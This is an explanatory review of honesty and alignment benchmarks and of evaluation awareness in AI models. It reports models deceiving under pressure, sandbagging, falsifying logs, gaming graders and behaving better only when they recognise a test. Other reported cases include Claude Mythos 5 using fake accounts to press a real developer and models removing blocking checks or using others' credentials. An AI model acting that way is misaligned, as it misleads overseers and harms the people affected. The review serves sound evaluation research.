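A more basic difficulty is that Ren and colleagues wrote the items so that a false reply could plausibly mislead someone, but didn't check whether the model meant it to. A model that drafts a false press statement might be lying, or it might be playing a role the user assigned. In a follow-up, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This makes the role-playing explanation less likely, at least for GPT-4o.

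### DeceptionBench

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DeceptionBench*, wrote 150 scenarios, 30 each in the economy, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. (A different benchmark with the same name, from Peking University, has 180 scenarios sorted by type of deception, such as flattery or deliberate underperformance. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) describes it.)

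Each of the 150 scenarios has three levels. Level 1 is a plain request, and level 2 adds a reward or a threat. At level 3, another model keeps rewriting the prompt until the tested model deceives or reaches a turn limit. The tested model writes a thought and a response, and GPT-4o labels each of the two as honest or deceptive.

| Model | Deceptive responses, level 1 | Level 3, with threats |
|---|---|---|
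| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 91.3% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that sustained pressure amplifies deception, but repetition alone would also make at least one deceptive answer more likely. If a model deceives in 30% of attempts, five independent attempts will produce at least one deceptive answer 83% of the time. Comparing the results under pressure with five attempts at the unchanged level 1 prompt would show how much the pressure adds.

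The main weakness of DeceptionBench is that its prompts openly state the plan to deceive. In one, the model plays a travel agent who has decided to claim falsely that a celebrity will spend a week in a certain city, and it must say how to make the announcement believable. A model that writes the announcement is helping with fraud, which is a failing, but it isn't deceiving the person who asked. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to help with deception more than a tendency to deceive.

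The labels seem fairly reliable, since GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 97.1% of 420 records. The differences between domains are less certain. People who labelled 600 samples for *DECOR* (2026) also found the most deception in entertainment, but they ranked the economy second, while Huang and colleagues had found relatively little there.

### D-REX

*D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) covers models that follow a harmful plan in their reasoning while giving the user a harmless-looking answer. The researchers ran a contest in which people wrote hidden instructions to make a model do this, and collected 8,162 samples from seven models. In one of the contest's seven scenarios, a history assistant had to answer ordinary questions correctly but quietly encourage conspiracy theories on sensitive topics.

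A response qualifies as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning adopts the harmful instructions and its final answer looks innocent. Four judge models score each criterion, and only the lowest score counts. The builders keep the samples private and plan to run submitted models themselves.

Success rates for prompts written against a particular model ranged from 28% for Amazon's Nova Pro to 42% for Qwen 3. For 500 prompts drawn from the whole contest, they ranged from 0.2% for Nova Pro to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

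Nova Pro's two results are hard to reconcile. If about a seventh of the 500 prompts targeted Nova Pro and 28% of those worked, they should have produced about 20 successes, but a 0.2% success rate on 500 prompts is only one success. Some other difference between the two tests must have mattered, so the ranking on the shared prompts needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

D-REX also tests obedience to someone else's instructions. A model with a low score resists a malicious operator, but it might still be dishonest when pursuing a goal of its own. Because the definition depends on written reasoning, D-REX would also miss a model that followed the plan without writing it down.

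### LieCraft

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-player game in which nobody orders the model to deceive. Each player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect at the start of every mission. Cooperators earn points by helping the mission and exposing defectors, while defectors earn more if they sabotage it without being caught. The players play cards, talk, and vote on whom to accuse. The rules stay the same across ten themes, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

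The researchers ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. They counted how often each model chose to defect and how often its sabotage succeeded, and they used GPT-4o to classify its deceptive statements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%. When Claude did defect, it was the most successful saboteur, so a model can be skilled at deception even if it rarely chooses to deceive.

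However, deception is part of the rules, so choosing to defect may be no more dishonest than bluffing at poker. The everyday themes are meant to reduce this problem, and they seem to do so for Claude, which cooperated in 76% of fantasy missions and 100% of hospital missions. But Gemma 3 27B cooperated in 85% of fantasy missions and only 36% of hospital missions. A model's average over ten themes therefore depends heavily on which themes the builders chose.

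A weak player may also choose a role without understanding the consequences. Olson and colleagues found that small models struggled with the game and that some announced they were defectors.

### Omission and strategic deception

A survey published in April 2026 found that existing tests concentrate on fabrication, with little coverage of omission or of strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to reach a goal. MASK excludes omission by design because it compares what a model states with what it believes, and a model that leaves out a fact has made no statement about it to compare.

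The LieCraft results suggest that a test looking only for false statements can miss nearly all of a model's successful deception. For 11 of the 12 models, outright falsehoods made up no more than 1% of the successful deceptive remarks that GPT-4o classified. Most models steered the discussion or blamed someone else.

Some newer tests cover more. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) divides 720 software-engineering items evenly between active and passive deception, and *DecepEval* (2026) tests agents in 28 settings, from clinical medicine to supply chains. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which an agent handles customer service at fictional institutions that follow real laws and policies. The benchmark checks what the agent knows before counting a response as a lie. Seven of its eight areas test whether the agent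 withholds a remedy that it owes the customer. Omission is easier to score here because the rules establish what the agent should have disclosed.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

An honesty test can also fail by measuring general ability instead of honesty. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written by some of the researchers who later built MASK, examined this possibility for a wide range of safety tests. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

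1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including GSM8K and MMLU.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most (the first principal component). It accounted for about 71% of the variation and served as a capability score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

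The table gives some of the results. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Resistance to misleading items | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Agreement with human preferences | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
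| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with the capability score or one another, so ETHICS, ANLI and TruthfulQA were at least as closely related to capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability.

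The choice of formula can decide which model scores better on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, are 0.09 and 0.24, and lower is better. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

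Evans and colleagues replied that a high correlation doesn't make TruthfulQA useless. A good score requires both knowledge and a disposition to tell the truth. If every company trains its models to be truthful, most of the remaining differences in score will come from knowledge, even though the training worked. They added that chat models score much better than base models with similar results on capability tests, which suggests that the later training improved truthfulness itself.

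This is a good reply to the claim that TruthfulQA measures only ability, but it doesn't justify citing a higher score as evidence that a new, more capable model is also more honest. To support that conclusion, a developer would have to show a larger gain than the increase in capability predicts.

A strong negative correlation with capability also needs careful interpretation. WMDP scores correlate with capability as strongly as TruthfulQA scores do, but negatively. This avoids the main concern of *Safetywashing*, that a company could improve a safety score just by building a better model, but the WMDP score still adds little to what capability tests already show. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test measures what its name suggests either, because Desai and colleagues found that safety tests with the same label often give conflicting results.

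### Training towards an honesty score

A model can easily improve its scores on these tests without becoming more honest, simply by saying less. A model that evaded every question under pressure would get a perfect honesty score on MASK, and one that always said "No comment" would be rated perfectly truthful on TruthfulQA. On MASK, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied about equally often, but Claude was explicitly honest more than twice as often. The MASK paper reports the share of explicitly honest answers beside the lie rate, so readers can see when a model scores better only because it evades more.

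Training on TruthfulQA's answers can teach a model to pick answers by their surface features. *Judging by the Cover* trained several classifiers on the two-option version, then tested them on 131 questions where the false answer had the features of a typical true one. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned what true answers look like in TruthfulQA. Training on the cleaned pairs raised its accuracy to 45.0%, still below chance.

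The evidence on MASK is more encouraging but less direct. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points. Training Llama 2 13B to make its internal activity resemble that of a model told to be honest raised its score by 13.1 points. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also uses MASK to test a method that adjusts a model's internal activity. These methods are general and don't involve practice on MASK's scenarios, so they show that the score can respond to attempts to make a model more honest, but not what would happen if a developer trained on the 1,000 public items.

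Comparing scores on MASK's public and held-out items could show whether a model had learned particular public items, but the original paper reports only combined results for the two sets. Even if the scores were equal, the model might not have become honest but only learned to handle prompts in MASK's style, perhaps because it recognised them as a test. A stronger check would be to train a model on MASK's public items and then test whether it still withholds refunds from the customers in KnownLieBench's scenarios.

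## Alignment tests for agents and models that recognise them

MASK and similar tests score what a model says in reply to a prompt. To test an agent that has tools and some freedom to act, testers give it a goal and an opportunity to act against its instructions or avoid oversight, then record what it does. These agent tests assess alignment, the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. They usually have no answer key to leak, but a model can learn to recognise such scenarios and behave well in them without behaving well elsewhere.

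### Hand-written scenarios and automated auditors

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, writes its scenarios by hand. In one, the agent must answer questions and learns that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. It can do its best or get questions wrong on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In a control version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. An agent that does worse only when a high score would block its deployment is probably sandbagging.

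Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe other scenarios from the same collection:

- The agent privately fills in a survey that will decide what powers it gets later. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The agent can hand over a different copy.
- The agent gets a software task that is impossible, and can falsely claim to have completed it.
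- The agent records measurements that exceed a limit, and can falsify the log to avoid penalties.

The instructions in the log scenario push the agent hard towards a goal, so an agent that falsifies the log may partly be obeying them. D-REX has the same problem. The survey doesn't push the agent in this way, so a false copy is better evidence of the model's own tendencies.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates most of this work.

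1. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its user.
2. An auditor model invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls.
3. The auditor reads each reply and adapts. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception.

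Apollo's scenarios put every model in the same situation, which makes comparisons easier, but they can become familiar. Petri produces new conversations each time, so there are no fixed items to memorise. Its scores are harder to compare because each model in effect takes a different test. The auditor also improvises the setting, which may introduce inconsistencies that reveal to the model that it is being tested.

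### How recognition inflates a score

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of the situations that give it an opportunity. If it recognises 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them. A model that misbehaves 0.4% of the time everywhere would get the same score. Test recognition therefore creates the same difficulty as leaked questions, even when no questions have leaked.

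Models can come to recognise alignment tests more often without being trained on them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage of reinforcement learning meant only to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3. During this stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply started to say this everywhere.

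Recognising tests is part of a broader habit that some researchers call metagaming, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the scenario. The habit probably grows because it helps a model earn reward on many kinds of task. When metagaming, a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the grader wants it to follow a harmful instruction.

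*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's behaviour might depend on signs that it is being tested. The model may have overfitted to the way tests look, or it may be pursuing different objectives in different settings. The second would be much more alarming, but the two can produce identical behaviour throughout a test.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

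The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, nine models classified 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agents' transcripts, so these tests were easy to spot. The models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, and some treated the question itself as evidence of a test.

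Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would have considered the possibility unprompted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

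Testers can instead search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. This catches only what the model writes down, so the third method looks at its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this with six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the network they calculated

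*v* = average of (activity on the real-user prompt − activity on the evaluator prompt)

They then scored other prompts by how far the model's activity pointed in the direction *v*. At the best layer, this score separated real conversations from MASK items with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, meaning that a randomly chosen real conversation had a more than 70% chance of scoring as more "real" than a randomly chosen MASK item. The two base models they checked already showed this separation.

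However, MASK items differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, and the internal score may partly reflect those differences. The score also correlated weakly with a judge's rating of the models' outputs, never exceeding 0.19 in size for any model or layer. For four of the six models, the best correlation was below the one for random directions. One reason may be that the models hardly ever mentioned being tested. The judge rated at least 93.9% of each model's outputs zero, which left little variation to correlate with the score. The study therefore doesn't show which measure is more accurate.

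### Levels in 2026

AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The figure does not measure how often the model was convinced of this, and it would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for the same model in real use.

Anthropic uses a different measure in its own audits. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

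| Model | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calls out the test or refuses to go on | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that it considers a test possible | about 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness that shapes a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's report on that model. The rows use different definitions, so they don't form a trend. Anthropic's four figures from a single method, from 32% to 43%, are better evidence that awareness is rising. OpenAI also found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

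cheema's complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 says little about what the awareness did. If it shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, readers need to know which way. A model that suspects a test might refuse a harmful request more readily, or it might go ahead because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company bases its argument on what has changed since earlier models. It accepted that greater abilities had weakened some of its supporting claims, but considered the remaining arguments sufficient. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating, but worried that this approach could lead to relying on an old argument for too long.

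### The anti-scheming experiment

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They taught o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read written principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

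The models also became more likely to mention that they were being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, says that some of the training at least doubled the rate. The researchers edited the models' reasoning to find out whether this affected their behaviour. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models took more covert actions when remarks about being tested were removed, and fewer when they were added. Awareness of being tested therefore caused at least part of the improvement in behaviour.

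The awareness of being tested that o3 wrote down probably explains only a small part of the fall in covert action. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the rate of such awareness as 2.3% before the training and 4.5% after. Even if the model would otherwise have acted covertly in every newly aware run, that would account for only 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall, or about a sixth. This estimate is valid only if the two sets of figures come from comparable runs, and it excludes any awareness that the model didn't write down, which could be much larger.

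### Suppressing the model's recognition of a test

Anthropic investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise a test without saying so. Its researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during training, and associated some of them with "fake or suspicious content" and with "rationalism and AI safety". These patterns were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed these patterns while the model worked through test scenarios.

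Longterm Wiki reports that the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. So the perfect score had depended partly on recognising the test. But Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that even with the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained only some of the improvement over those models. It suspected that noticing a test reminded the model of its principles, and that the model wasn't trying to fool anyone.

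If the suppression was incomplete, as the 40% suggests, the experiment could understate the effect of awareness. It could also overstate the effect, because the suppressed patterns may have other functions. A model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might behave worse for that reason alone. Heidari and colleagues, who also altered internal activity, found that strong changes made some models produce empty or broken replies.

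### When awareness makes little difference, or makes things worse

In a simpler experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a scenario that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence in the prompt telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the sentence added, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

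These results cover one scenario, and peralice, who calls the work very tentative, chose the sentence because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. But the rest of the post also suggests that much of Fable 5.2's improvement may be specific to scenarios that look like tests. On peralice's benchmark of temptations to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Yet on an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the weakness, and peralice's impression was that outside the obvious traps it games graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

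o3 resembled Fable 5.1. As its training went on, it reasoned more and more about who might be checking its answers in the survey scenario, but the rate at which it gave the safety board false answers ended up about where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same in several other scenarios, where misbehaviour stayed high or increased despite frequent metagaming.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real coding sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with only 4.6% to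 23.5% of the real ones.

What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it.

| Model's guess about the test | Share of attempts that respected the warning |
|---|---|
| It tests whether I respect warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| It tests whether I resist malicious instructions planted in the material | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a good reason to ignore it. The table doesn't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a badly worded warning might lead to both the wrong guess and the wrong action. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones. But the study undermines the common assumption that test scores always overstate how well a model behaves. A tester who knows only that a model was aware of being tested therefore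 can't tell whether to adjust its score up or down.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI had left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when tested, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

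### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

Developers train models to avoid the failures that a test reveals. This doesn't undermine the test if the good behaviour carries over to situations that don't resemble it.

The anti-scheming study provides some evidence that training against covert actions carries over to new situations. Its 26 tests covered more than 180 environments, most of them well outside the training material, and covert actions still fell about thirtyfold. But all of these were tests, so the result shows only that the training carried over from some artificial scenarios to others. The improvement was also fragile, since covert actions increased again when the researchers later trained a model purely for performance.

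o3's ordinary alignment training had less even results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late checkpoint from its training for ability with the version that OpenAI released.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging on questions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |

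The apparently complete success in the log scenario may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it learned to stop writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. The sandbagging result got worse under the same training, so success in one scenario was a poor guide to another.

Anthropic studied the reverse case in August 2026. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal model elsewhere, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it in a prompt that it would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise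 refused.

If bad habits learned on graded tasks can stay confined to graded tasks, good habits might too. This is only an analogy, because Anthropic was training for cheating, not good conduct. The best direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which compares six models in tests and real use and reports that those with higher test scores also tended to respect warnings more in real use. The test therefore helped to rank the models, even though it gave the wrong level for every one. Six models from one company are a small sample, and respecting a warning is a fairly minor matter compared with the sabotage and deception in Apollo's scenarios.

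### Making scenarios harder to recognise

The obvious response is to make scenarios more realistic. Version 2.0 of Petri includes a classifier that checks whether a scenario is realistic, and Longterm Wiki reports that it reduced evaluation awareness by 47.3%. With the same reduction, a model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs would still do so in about half of them. AISI simulates the work that models do inside AI companies to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Anthropic bases some scenarios on records of real internal work and adds realistic infrastructure.

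OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Models become better at spotting odd tool results, invented data and overly convenient obstacles. A fall in measured awareness can also mean that a model mentions its suspicions less often. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and therefore doesn't want to rely on realism alone.

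### Tests drawn from real use

OpenAI also uses a method it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to conversations that users had with an earlier one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that when OpenAI applied this method to coding tasks from its own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of cases. The requests are genuine, so nothing in them was written to provoke the model. For agents, however, another model has to make up the tool results, and mistakes in them can reveal that the setting is artificial.

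Ordinary conversations contain few opportunities for serious harm, so a sample of them can easily miss rare failures. Some failures need conditions that never occur in the sample. Monitoring the model in live use has the same limitation, and the monitors may miss failures that do occur.

OpenAI tries to fill this gap with auditor agents, which work much like Petri but use a lot of computing power. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A failure of this kind is informative even if the model suspected a test, though the study of warnings suggests checking what the model thought was happening. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argues that we shouldn't expect such audits to catch even consistently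 misaligned models if those models are good enough at noticing and gaming oversight.

### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements could in principle reveal evaluation awareness that does not appear in a model's reasoning. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo Research reported being unable to properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model's evaluation awareness was so strong. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside testers need access to models' internals to run experiments like Anthropic's suppression of test recognition. Testers currently usually depend on the developer for this access.

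Access to a model's internals wouldn't settle whether it recognised a test, because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised to check a probe against. A probe can respond to the style of a prompt, and a suppression experiment can disturb more than it was meant to. These measurements are most convincing when they predict a change in behaviour that testers then observe.

A developer can also aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. Testers can easily check for it by running each scenario with and without a statement that it is a test, and publishing both results. Fable 5.2 failed such a check. But a model could pass by recognising the scenario as a test both times, so the check needs scenarios that the model doesn't already suspect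 are tests.
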